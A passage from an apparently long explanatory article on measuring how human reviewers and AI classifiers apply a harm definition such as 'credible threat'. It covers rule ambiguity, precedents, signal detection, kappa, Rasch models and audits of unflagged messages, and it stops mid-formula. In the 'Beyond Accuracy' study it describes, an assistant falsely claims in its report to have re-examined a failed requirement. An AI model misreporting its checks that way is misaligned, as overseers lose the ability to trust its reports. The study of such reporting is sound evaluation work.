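Unanimous models can also all be wrong, because they train on overlapping data, and four of the six in the WildChat test come from OpenAI. They can also all apply a faulty definition correctly. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and on HarmBench it missed 65% of the harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four reviewers had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several models could have applied that version perfectly, agreed with each other and missed the same requests. Version 1.5 of the constitution still missed 48% of the harassment.

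Both authors work for AI Defense, a Cisco business that sells this kind of protection. They haven't published the constitutions because the examples in them could help attackers, so nobody outside Cisco can repeat the test exactly. They do acknowledge that the method doesn't settle every case. When the strongest models still disagreed, each usually cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The conservatism setting was supposed to settle that, but models interpreted the same "HIGH" or "MODERATE" setting differently.

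### Measuring how far readings diverge

He and colleagues put a number on the ambiguity of a rule. They have several readers apply it to the same case and calculate the Shannon entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. If p is the share of readers giving each answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose 12 readers apply the draft definition to a message, and 9 call it a threat while 3 don't. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. It would be 0 if the readers were unanimous, 0.41 with a single dissenter and 1 with an even split. Three votes for "threat" and nine against would also give 0.81, so we can't tell from the entropy which side of the line a case fell on, or whether the line has moved.

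He and colleagues adapted principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 56 rules for how an AI system should reply to users. They then asked five open models whether replies in WildChat complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases.

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to leave the rule unchanged and tell every model how to read it. They turned twelve of the conventions courts use for this into instructions, such as "Narrow" (stay close to the wording) and "Broad" (serve the rule's purpose). On the five rules that had divided the models most, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such instruction. The right instruction depended on the rule, though. For a rule that required a reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions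 created more disagreement than they removed.

When given no instruction on how to interpret the rules, the five models tended to read most of them broadly and a few narrowly. A company that doesn't tell its classifier how to read "a real person or group that the writer could find" is therefore accepting its current model's interpretation, which may change when the company switches models.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here a single model played all twelve readers by following each of the twelve instructions in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful version of the method, He and colleagues trained the smaller model with a reward that depended 80% on agreement among the readers and 20% on staying close to the original text. These are the average entropies over 5,000 conversations for the best revisions:

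| Subject of the rule | Original | Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property, family | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
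| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The entropy falls close to zero, but the revision changes the meaning of the rule about torture, Rule 2 in the study. The original requires a reply to speak out against torture, while the revision only forbids supporting it. A neutral account of how a medieval rack worked therefore breaks the original but complies with the revision. He and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions require different things, although their discussion mixes up which is the original. Yet most of the seven people they asked thought the revision mostly kept the meaning.

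The change of meaning probably explains much of the gain in consistency. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe "opposes" it, though nobody thinks the recipe condones it. The new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. Keeping a revision close to the original text doesn't prevent such a change of meaning, since He and colleagues measured closeness in characters, and a word as short as "not" barely affects that measure.

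Their simpler method, which asked a model for better wordings without training it, strayed further from the original meaning. It turned "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. The model had evidently tailored the rule to the few difficult conversations it was shown.

The same thing could easily happen to a definition of threats. If readers keep disagreeing about veiled statements, the quickest way to make them agree is to require an explicit threat, but then the statement from the man who knows when his boss locks up would no longer count. A policy owner who approves a revision should see which past cases would be decided differently, as well as how much agreement has improved.

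### Discretion and wording

Even a carefully drafted definition leaves its readers some discretion. He et al. credit 2025 work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues with drawing attention to how much discretion people and models have when they judge which of two AI responses better follows a set of principles. People may use this discretion arbitrarily, and a model trained on their choices may fail to reproduce how they used it. Suppose reviewers usually excuse angry messages from customers but treat those from former partners as dangerous, though the draft definition doesn't tell them to. A classifier trained on their labels might learn this pattern, or only a crude version that treats any message containing the word "ex" as a threat.

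The previous section recommended that reviewers record which clause each label is based on. That record is also the best way to see where they are using discretion. Majumdar and colleagues show that this works for models too. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited similar rules when they agreed about a post and quite different ones when they disagreed. Each model also never cited about half of the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy. A policy owner can't tell from this alone whether the unused rules cover rare harms or the models ignore them, but has good reason to check.

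Turning a definition into instructions for a model adds another source of variation. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when a company puts its written policy directly into a language model's instructions. It cites experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capital letters and spacing, changed how models performed, although a human reader would regard the two versions as the same policy. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, point out that a company can't inspect a model to see whether it has understood a policy, so it has to compare the model's decisions with people's. Even a change of layout therefore needs a new version number and a fresh test on reference cases, which are cases with agreed rulings that the organisation keeps out of the instructions.

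### Deciding from precedents

A definition can't contain every ruling an organisation will make. Courts deal with this through precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how an earlier case can guide later ones, either as an example of how the law applies or as a source of a rule. Caputo notes that precedents get their force from binding judges who would have decided otherwise. In harm flagging, a precedent is a decided case, with its reasons, that the organisation shows to reviewers or models to guide later decisions.

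Suppose the case about the former employer is recorded as a threat, and then this message arrives about a colleague: "Her shift ends at ten and she walks home alone. She'll learn."

To retrieve relevant precedents, a computer converts each decided case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then picks the cases nearest to the new message. These probably include the employer case and one that reviewers cleared, in which a worried father wrote that his daughter finishes late and walks home alone.

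The reviewer *compares* them by asking whether the reason for each old decision applies to the new message. Both the man with the grudge and the new writer know their target's routine and hint at punishment. The father also knew a routine but wished nobody harm, so his case doesn't apply, however similar the words are.

To *decide*, she follows the precedents that apply and flags the message. If they had conflicted, she would have had to weigh them against each other or send the case to the policy owner.

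Last, she *records her reason*: "Veiled warning plus knowledge of when the target is alone, as in the employer case." Without it, a later reviewer might think the message counted because it mentions a woman walking home.

Chen and Zhang turned the first three steps into a system that they first posted in 2023. To save work, the published version, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), leaves out the reasons. A person or a model only marks which of 15 retrieved cases count as precedents, and the system derives the decision from those. They tested it with 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and with 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated the toxicity of posts. The same people or a language model made other decisions using written guidelines instead.

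In four of the five groups, people's decisions matched the known answers 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more often with precedents than with guidelines, and the models' decisions 20.8 to 32.9 points more often. In the fifth group, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their conduct, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates more ambiguity than the others.

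The "known answers" were a group's earlier decisions, and the precedents came from the same data. So the experiment shows that precedents convey a group's habits better than its written guidelines do, but not that those habits are good.

The most useful finding is that precedents helped mainly when people had to follow them. The people who marked precedents also gave their own verdict, which they could base on anything. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate, statistically, than verdicts from guidelines. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free verdicts beating the guidelines by 20 points. An organisation that adopts binding precedents for consistency has to accept that reviewers will repeat a mistaken one until somebody with authority overturns it.

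### Instructions compared with examples

Language models have become much better at following long instructions since 2023, which weakens the case for relying on precedents alone. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared written policies with precedents, using 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves. In one condition, models received the policy in varying detail, up to about 3,000 words of definitions, principles and specific rules. In the other, they received past decisions by Bluesky's own moderation service, ten for each type of violation, plus ten safe posts.

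Detailed instructions helped. Adding specific rules to bare definitions roughly halved how often models flagged posts and brought them closer to the human labels. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best results with instructions and with examples look almost identical if one considers only the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

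| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Gemini's decisions barely change, but the other two models' thresholds for flagging a violation shift. With examples, GPT-5.6 catches 88% of the violations instead of 58% and raises more false alarms, while its F1 score hardly changes. An overseer who compared only F1 scores would conclude that examples and instructions were interchangeable. All of these numbers are rough because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so recall depends on about 27 posts and each one changes it by nearly four percentage points.

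Examples also cost more than instructions because the model has to read them, and look at their images, for every post. With Gemini and GPT-5.6, labelling with examples cost roughly three times as much.

Models did best when shown typical examples of each violation. When shown the past violations most similar to the post in question, they flagged too much. Chen and Zhang's method also depends on finding similar cases, but it retrieved cases that had gone either way. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved only posts that Bluesky had moderated, and took the safe examples from a separate collection gathered from verified organisations. A sarcastic but harmless post would therefore be shown alongside ten rude posts that resembled it and no harmless ones that did. If that explains why the results differ, a file of precedents needs harmless posts that resemble violations as much as it needs the violations.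 Some of the precedents were also mistakes by the researchers' standards. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged only 84% to be unsafe.

Instructions and examples don't help much if the model can't depart from its training. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained to detect its own fixed list of harms. Given Bluesky's full policy, it had an F1 score of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it came from.

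For "credible threat of violence", the sensible arrangement is a written definition that includes a few typical examples, plus a file of precedents for reviewers to consult when the definition doesn't settle a case. If reviewers keep consulting the same precedent, the policy owner can turn it into a boundary note.

### How small analogies move the line

Precedents carry a risk that definitions don't. In this invented series, all the messages are about a landlord, and a reviewer flags each one because it resembles the one before:

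1. "I'll be outside his house at six on Friday with the knife." This meets the definition.
2. "I'll be outside his house at six on Friday." Like message 1, it gives a place and a time.
3. "I know where he lives. He'll be sorry." Like message 2, it shows that the writer can find him.
4. "I know which street he lives on. Karma will find him." Like message 3, it combines a location with a warning.
5. "He lives on my street, and I hope he gets what's coming to him." Like message 4, it mentions a street and looks forward to his suffering.

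Each comparison is defensible, but message 5 is a wish, which the draft definition excludes. A reviewer who had compared it with message 1 would have seen that message 5 mentions no weapon, time or plan. If reviewers treat cases within five points of each other as alike on a severity scale from 0 to 100, eight steps of four points lower the line from 60 to 28.

This is the sorites argument again, except that each flag in a file of precedents binds the next reviewer, while a reviewer who reasons her way down the series privately binds nobody else. Retrieval by similarity makes the problem worse, because the cases most similar to a new message will often be the latest links in the chain, and the original case may no longer be among the 15 that the reviewer sees. Cleared cases can form a chain in the opposite direction, from the leftovers up towards the knife. Where the two chains meet will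 then depend on the order in which messages happened to arrive.

An organisation can slow this down by having reviewers check every case against the definition as well as the nearest precedent, and by always showing them the case that started the chain. It can also allow only the policy owner to turn a decision into a precedent. This matters most when an AI system makes the decisions, since it could get from message 1 to message 5 in an afternoon. Written reasons make a bad decision in the chain easier to find. For example, message 3 was flagged because the writer knows where the landlord lives, which is also true of harmless people such as the postman.

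## Measuring where people and models draw the line

Once an organisation has a definition, it can show the same messages to its reviewers and its AI system and compare their flags. Most people summarise the comparison in an agreement score, which doesn't separate disagreement about which messages are more threatening from disagreement about where to start flagging. Suppose the reviewers and the AI rank 100 messages in the same order by how threatening they are. The reviewers flag the worst 10 and the AI flags the worst 30. They agree on 80 messages, the 10 that both flag and the 70 that neither does.

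Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as the most commonly used index for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged independently at their own rate. Both would then flag 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of the messages and both clear 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%, so p_e is 0.66 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement.

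When one party flags 10% of messages and the other flags 30%, kappa can't exceed 0.41, however well they both judge how threatening a message is. If the AI flagged only the worst 10 messages, kappa would be 1. A manager who sees 0.41 might wrongly conclude that the AI is bad at judging threats and ask for a better model.

Now suppose the reviewers and the AI each flag 25 of the 100 messages, but have only 14 in common. Kappa is again 0.41. This time they flag equally often but disagree about which messages are threatening, so changing where either draws the line won't help.

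Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no answer for 53 of 60 eyes. Because 52 of the shared answers were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. If 27 had been "yes" and 26 "no", the same 88% agreement would have given 0.77. Real threats are rare, so reviewers and an AI system that agree on nearly all of a day's messages can still have a low kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that the same distortion can arise when one rater gives one of the answers much more often, as an AI system with a low threshold for flagging does.

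### Separating skill from the position of the line

Signal detection theory measures each of the two problems with a separate number. It assumes that every message gives a judge some evidence, and that the judge flags the message if the evidence exceeds a fixed line. Messages inside the category tend to give more evidence than messages outside it, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's line relative to the midpoint between the centres. A judge with a higher c needs more evidence to flag a message.

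Both numbers come from the hit rate H, the share of cases inside the category that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of cases outside it that the judge flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations. It is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose that reviewers flag 80% of credible threats and 10% of harmless messages, while the AI flags 95% and 32%. These are invented figures:

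| Judge | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| AI system | 95% | 32% | 1.64 | −0.47 | 2.11 | −0.59 |

The AI tells threats from harmless messages as well as the reviewers do, but it needs much less evidence to flag a message. If it raised its criterion by 0.81, it would flag about 80% of threats and 10% of harmless messages, as they do. Adjusting the criterion is enough to close this gap, while fixing a low d′ would take a better model or clearer instructions.

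Accuracy would not have revealed this. If half of the messages were threats, the reviewers would be right 85% of the time and the AI 81.5%, so the AI would look like a slightly worse judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of whether models know when to use a software tool. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the cases that needed the tool and those that didn't. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

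Equal values of d′ and c don't guarantee the same decisions. Two judges who both have an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, but make their mistakes independently, agree on only 68% of the threats and 82% of the harmless messages. An overseer therefore needs to look at individual disagreements even after matching the rates.

If a judge catches every threat, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and to do the same with false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about whether a teammate is an AI. With the correction, a judge who catches 10 threats out of 10 gets a z(H) of 1.69, and one who catches 50 out of 50 gets 2.33. Perfect scores on sets of different sizes therefore give different values of d′.

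The formulas also assume that both curves are equally wide. Researchers can drop this assumption if judges give graded confidence ratings as well as a yes or no. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applied this method to three language models over 168,000 trials. The study tested whether changing a model's temperature, the setting for how random its answers are, would shift only its criterion. Changing the temperature also changed discriminability, so an organisation should measure its AI system at the temperature it uses in practice.

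### How the prompt moves a model's criterion

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both numbers in five language models that checked another assistant's work. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had listed several requirements. The recommendation either met them all or failed one, and the checking model could see customer reviews that exposed any failure. Rejecting a bad recommendation counted as a hit, and rejecting a good one counted as a false alarm. The researchers varied how much the assistant reported about its own checks, from nothing to an eight-step report. When the recommendation was bad, the assistant falsely claimed in the longest report that it had re-examined the failed requirement.

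One might expect a reassuring report to make the checking models careless. Instead, they became more suspicious:

| Assistant's account of its checks | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 75% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Step-by-step report | 70% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Report with an extra claim of verification | 70% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

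Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' discriminability, their ability to tell good recommendations from bad, held steady while their criterion shifted towards rejection. An organisation looking only at accuracy would have thought that this ability was getting worse.

The direction of the change in c is convincing, but the values exaggerate its size. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation throughout, and the hit rate rose only from 98.6% to 100%, or by about four judgments out of 285. At such extreme rates, a small change in the hit rate produces a large change in z, so those four judgments account for more than half of the change in c and also make d′ unreliable. The rise in false alarms from 39% to 60% is much stronger evidence because it reflects dozens of judgments.

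The five models differed widely. The share of good recommendations that Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the share for two of Anthropic's Claude models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. In about 60% of these false alarms, the model's stated reason was that the reviews didn't name the restaurant. Adding the name to each review cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest report from 96% to 65%, although the rate still rose as the reports got longer. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when the model rightly accepted one.

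No people did the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how far the models' criterion is from a human one. It does show that material irrelevant to the right answer can shift a criterion. If a company starts attaching an AI agent's account of its own actions to the conversations its flagging system reads, it should measure the criterion again.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also move the criterion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, telling them in some prompts that 20% of the texts came from an AI and in others 80%. Raising the stated share moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons the criterion didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Swapping the order of the two possible answers moved the criterion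 by 0.78 on average, almost as much as the gap between the reviewers and the AI in the invented example. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together.

A model may also be biased toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool in a given situation was wise, and then asked the reverse, for example whether it was a mistake. Most of the models tended not to approve the tool under either wording. But four of them, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, mostly had a strong bias toward answering "No". Such a model would appear slow to flag threats if asked "Is this a credible threat?" and quick to flag them if asked "Is this message harmless?" Asking both questions about the same messages separates a bias toward a word from the model's threshold for the harm.

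An organisation also cannot assume that a new version of a model uses the same criterion as the old one. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B of the same size and found that one tended to withhold approval for actions, while the other approved them too readily.

### Building a set of reference cases

An organisation can calculate a hit rate only after someone has decided which messages are threats, so it needs reference cases with agreed rulings. It should test people and the AI on the same cases because, as Dong and colleagues point out, c depends on which cases are in the set.

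Suppose an AI flags every message that it scores at 60 or more on a severity scale from 0 to 100. We test it on two invented sets of messages. In both sets, the threats score 80 on average, and the scores of threats and of harmless messages each have a standard deviation of 20. The harmless messages in the first set are mostly recipes and homework, and average 30. The midpoint between the two averages is 55. The AI's line is a quarter of a standard deviation above that midpoint, so c is +0.25. In the second set, the harmless messages are mostly angry jokes and average 50, which moves the midpoint to 65 and makes c −0.25. The AI seems reluctant to flag messages in the first set and quick to flag them in the second, though its line is at 60 in both.

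A set of only obvious cases would be of little use. If reviewers flag messages starting at 50 and the AI starting at 70, they will agree about every recipe and every message that names the knife. The set needs plenty of messages between the two lines, and since nobody knows in advance where the lines are, it should cover the whole middle of the scale.

An organisation can collect messages from real traffic, including many that nobody flagged, and ask about ten people whether they would flag each one. A set of 240 might contain 40 messages that almost none of these raters would flag, 40 that almost all of them would, and 160 in between. If real messages are scarce, the organisation can write variants of the ones it has, as Li and colleagues did using a language model.

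Disagreement among people isn't enough to find every difficult case, because models can struggle with different ones. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared how eight people and 17 language models rated 1,600 news summaries for qualities such as coherence and factual consistency. The two groups' estimates of each summary's overall quality had a correlation of 0.37. To estimate how hard each case was to judge, the researchers measured how far ratings strayed from what one would predict from the summary and the rater. For individual qualities of individual summaries, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was only 0.15. Some of this may be noise, since each estimate for people rests on eight ratings. But models found factual consistency much harder than people did, and people had more trouble with coherence.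 The 160 messages in the middle should therefore include some on which the AI changes its answer when asked again, even if all ten people agree about them.

Matched pairs are useful too. Dong and colleagues wrote many of their questions by keeping the tool and changing the situation, so that a humidifier was the right answer for a dry room but not for a wet one. In a set of threats, one case could be a man with a grudge who knows when a colleague walks home alone, and its match could be a worried father who knows the same about his daughter. A judge who reacts only to the words about walking home will flag both or neither.

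Next, whoever has authority over the definition should rule on each case and write down the reason, without seeing the AI's answer. Some borderline cases will end without an agreed ruling. These can't count towards a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, but the organisation should list them separately and report how many there are. If it drops them without reporting them, the set gets easier and every judge's d′ goes up.

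The people or AI systems that make the rulings shouldn't also be the ones whose threshold the set measures, since they would be marking their own work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how well 60 combinations of model and settings judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. For 553 of the answers, they took the verdict shared by at least 90% of the combinations as the truth. The average accuracy of 96.5% therefore partly measures how often the models agreed with each other, as the researchers acknowledge.

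For a separate task on toxic language, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 15 people rate each of 600 sentences. They set 79 aside to use as examples in prompts and tested the models only on the other 521. An organisation should also keep its prompt examples separate from its test cases, because a model can repeat a ruling given in its prompt without judging the message.

The set also has to be big enough. With 50 threats and 50 harmless messages, the reviewers' c of +0.22 would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. With 200 of each, it would be about ±0.15. The smaller set is enough to detect a gap of 0.81 between people and an AI, but not to tell whether a change of 0.2 after a software update is real.

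As with Li and colleagues' prompts, so many of the cases are borderline that error rates on the set don't describe ordinary traffic.

### Putting cases, questions and raters on one scale

Hit rates require every message to be either inside the category or outside it, and every judge to see comparable messages. Real reviewers work through different queues and may answer several questions about each message. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, can handle both. It places messages, questions, raters and the steps of the rating scale on a single scale, using this equation:

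log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a message a rating of k (say, "strongly agree") instead of the rating just below it ("agree"). On the right, θ is how severe the message is, δ is how hard it is for a message to score highly on the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving up to k from the rating below.

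For a yes-or-no question, the model has no τ_k term. Suppose a message has a θ of 1.0 and the question "Does the writer show a concrete sign of planning?" has a δ of 0.8. A reviewer with an α of 0.5 has log-odds of 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is a 43% chance of answering yes. An AI system with an α of −0.7 has log-odds of 0.9, or a 71% chance. The difference of 1.2 between their α values is the distance between their thresholds. Researchers can estimate this distance even if the two mostly rated different messages, as long as they rated enough of the same ones.

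Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare how people and AI systems rate hate speech. They started with a public collection of 50,070 social media comments, about which 11,143 people had answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for violence or genocide. They fixed θ and δ at the values estimated from people's answers, then estimated α for nine language models using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

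They call α "severity", in the sense that a severe examiner gives low marks. A low mark for hate speech means that the comment isn't hateful, so a severe rater in this study flags less. The term can mislead because a content moderator would probably use it for someone who flags more.

All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, at −0.18, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, which puts them closer to people. The collection of comments dates from 2020, so part of the gap could reflect changes since then in what people consider hateful.

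Models and people differed most in where they drew the line. Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments, and it ordered the comments almost the same way as the scale based on people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This is similar to the 100 messages at the start of the section, which both parties ranked identically.

But a single severity figure hides differences between questions. Every model answered yes to whether a comment was hate speech more readily than the model's overall severity predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models generally answered yes less readily than predicted. About 88% of both people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models take the extreme questions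 more literally and apply the general label to almost any negative remark near the name of a group. If a company made its AI system less likely to flag any kind of harm, in order to match people on "hate speech", the system might miss more calls for violence.

The models' severity also varied with the target of a comment. Given each model's overall severity, all nine were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and they were generally less likely than expected to rate comments about gay people that way. Most models also flagged less when the questions ran from genocide down to general sentiment, although the effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable. When the researchers asked the questions one at a time, MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

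The Rasch model can also show that a rating scale has too many steps. It should take a worse comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the AI models' steps were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mean a worse comment. The AI models still agreed well with each other on the violence question. An organisation that finds steps out of order should merge some of them or ask a yes-or-no question instead.

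### When the same words mean different things

The choice of number scale can affect how closely models' ratings match people's. In their toxicity task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 combinations of ten models, three levels of detail in the prompt and four number scales. They converted every rating to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared the results with people's average rating. On three of the number scales, a combination's average rating was typically 0.10 to 0.13 points away from people's. On the fourth, which ran from −3 to 3, the models rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average.

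The researchers attribute the problem to 0 looking like "neutral". In their account, a model uses 0 to mark a sentence as harmless, but 0 is the middle of its scale and converts to a 4, which the instructions for people described as "moderately toxic". Prompts that spelled out what each number meant reduced the problem. If sentences were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a shift of 0.31 would push about 5% of them over any fixed cutoff.

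Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report that two older toxicity classifiers rated sentences too low, Detoxify by 1.03 points and Google's Perspective by 0.82. That comparison may be unfair, since Perspective gives the probability that a sentence is toxic, not how toxic it is.

In the exam-answer task, more detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy but changed the kind of mistakes the models made. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81% of the models' errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, there are only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the shift involves a handful of answers for each version. Still, it went in the same direction for nine of the ten models.

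People have similar trouble with scale words. One reviewer's "serious" may be another's "moderate", even when they see a message in the same way. Gary King and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents claimed more influence than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Respondents then used the same scale to rate short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less influence. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

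These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes, and the same method can compare reviewers with an AI system. In this invented example, both rate three fixed messages and one new message from 0 to 100:

| Message | Reviewer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette A: joke about leftovers | 5 | 20 |
| Vignette B: veiled threat to a former employer | 40 | 65 |
| Vignette C: name, address, time and knife | 90 | 95 |
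| New message | 50 | 60 |

The AI rates the new message as less serious than the reviewer does, even though it gives the message a higher raw score, because it places the message below the veiled threat and the reviewer places it above. To record this, the organisation can replace each score with a position relative to the vignettes. Three vignettes create seven positions: below A, level with A, between A and B, and so on up to above C. The reviewer's 50 becomes position 5 and the AI's 60 becomes position 3.

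Vignettes are easier to agree on than reference cases because nobody has to rule on whether a vignette is a threat. But the method assumes that each judge uses the scale the same way for vignettes as for real messages, and that all judges understand the vignettes as describing the same levels of severity. If the AI rated the joke about leftovers above the veiled threat, the second assumption would have failed, and the organisation would need to find out what the AI takes a threat to be before correcting its scores.

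The first assumption is doubtful for AI systems, because Sachdeva and Boudol found that models rate more or less severely depending on the question and the target. Vignettes about employers may not correct scores for messages about former partners, so each common type of target needs its own vignettes. The AI should also rate each vignette in a separate session, because vignettes in the same prompt as the new message may act as examples and shift the threshold the organisation is trying to measure.

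## Checking thresholds when no right answer can be observed

Reference cases can't show how many threats an AI system misses in ordinary traffic, where reviewers mostly read what it flags.

### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose an AI system flags 200 of 10,000 messages as credible threats, and reviewers accept 180 of the flags. The flags look right 90% of the time to the overseer. She then has reviewers read 500 messages drawn at random from the 9,800 that the AI didn't flag, and they find 5 that they would have flagged. That 1% rate implies about 98 missed threats in the 9,800. The AI therefore caught about 180 of the 278 messages that reviewers would flag, or 65%.

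Another sample of 500 could easily have contained two threats or eight instead of five. The 95% confidence interval for the share of messages that are missed threats runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, or from 32 to 227 messages. So the AI may have caught as few as 44% of the threats or as many as 85%. If the reviewers read four times as many messages, 2,000, and found 20 threats, that range would narrow by about half, to between 54% and 75%. Even if they found none in 500, the AI could still have missed up to about 59 threats.

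The overseer can learn more from the same reading time by taking extra messages from just below the AI's line, if she weights each one by the number of messages it represents. She still needs some from the bottom of the scale, because a threat the AI doesn't recognise will get a low score. She should also mix in flagged messages without saying which are which, since reviewers who know the AI cleared a message may expect it to be harmless.

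The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the reviewers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* criticises a similar omission in tests that use language models as judges, which usually allow for sampling error but not for doubt about how good the judge is. If the reviewers in the example wrongly flag 1 in 200 harmless messages, two or three of the five messages they flagged are mistakes. The number of missed threats then falls to about 49, which means the AI caught 79% of threats.

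An audit also helps with a figure that managers like to quote, the number of flags. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the adjustments. For an AI system with a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the standard correction is:

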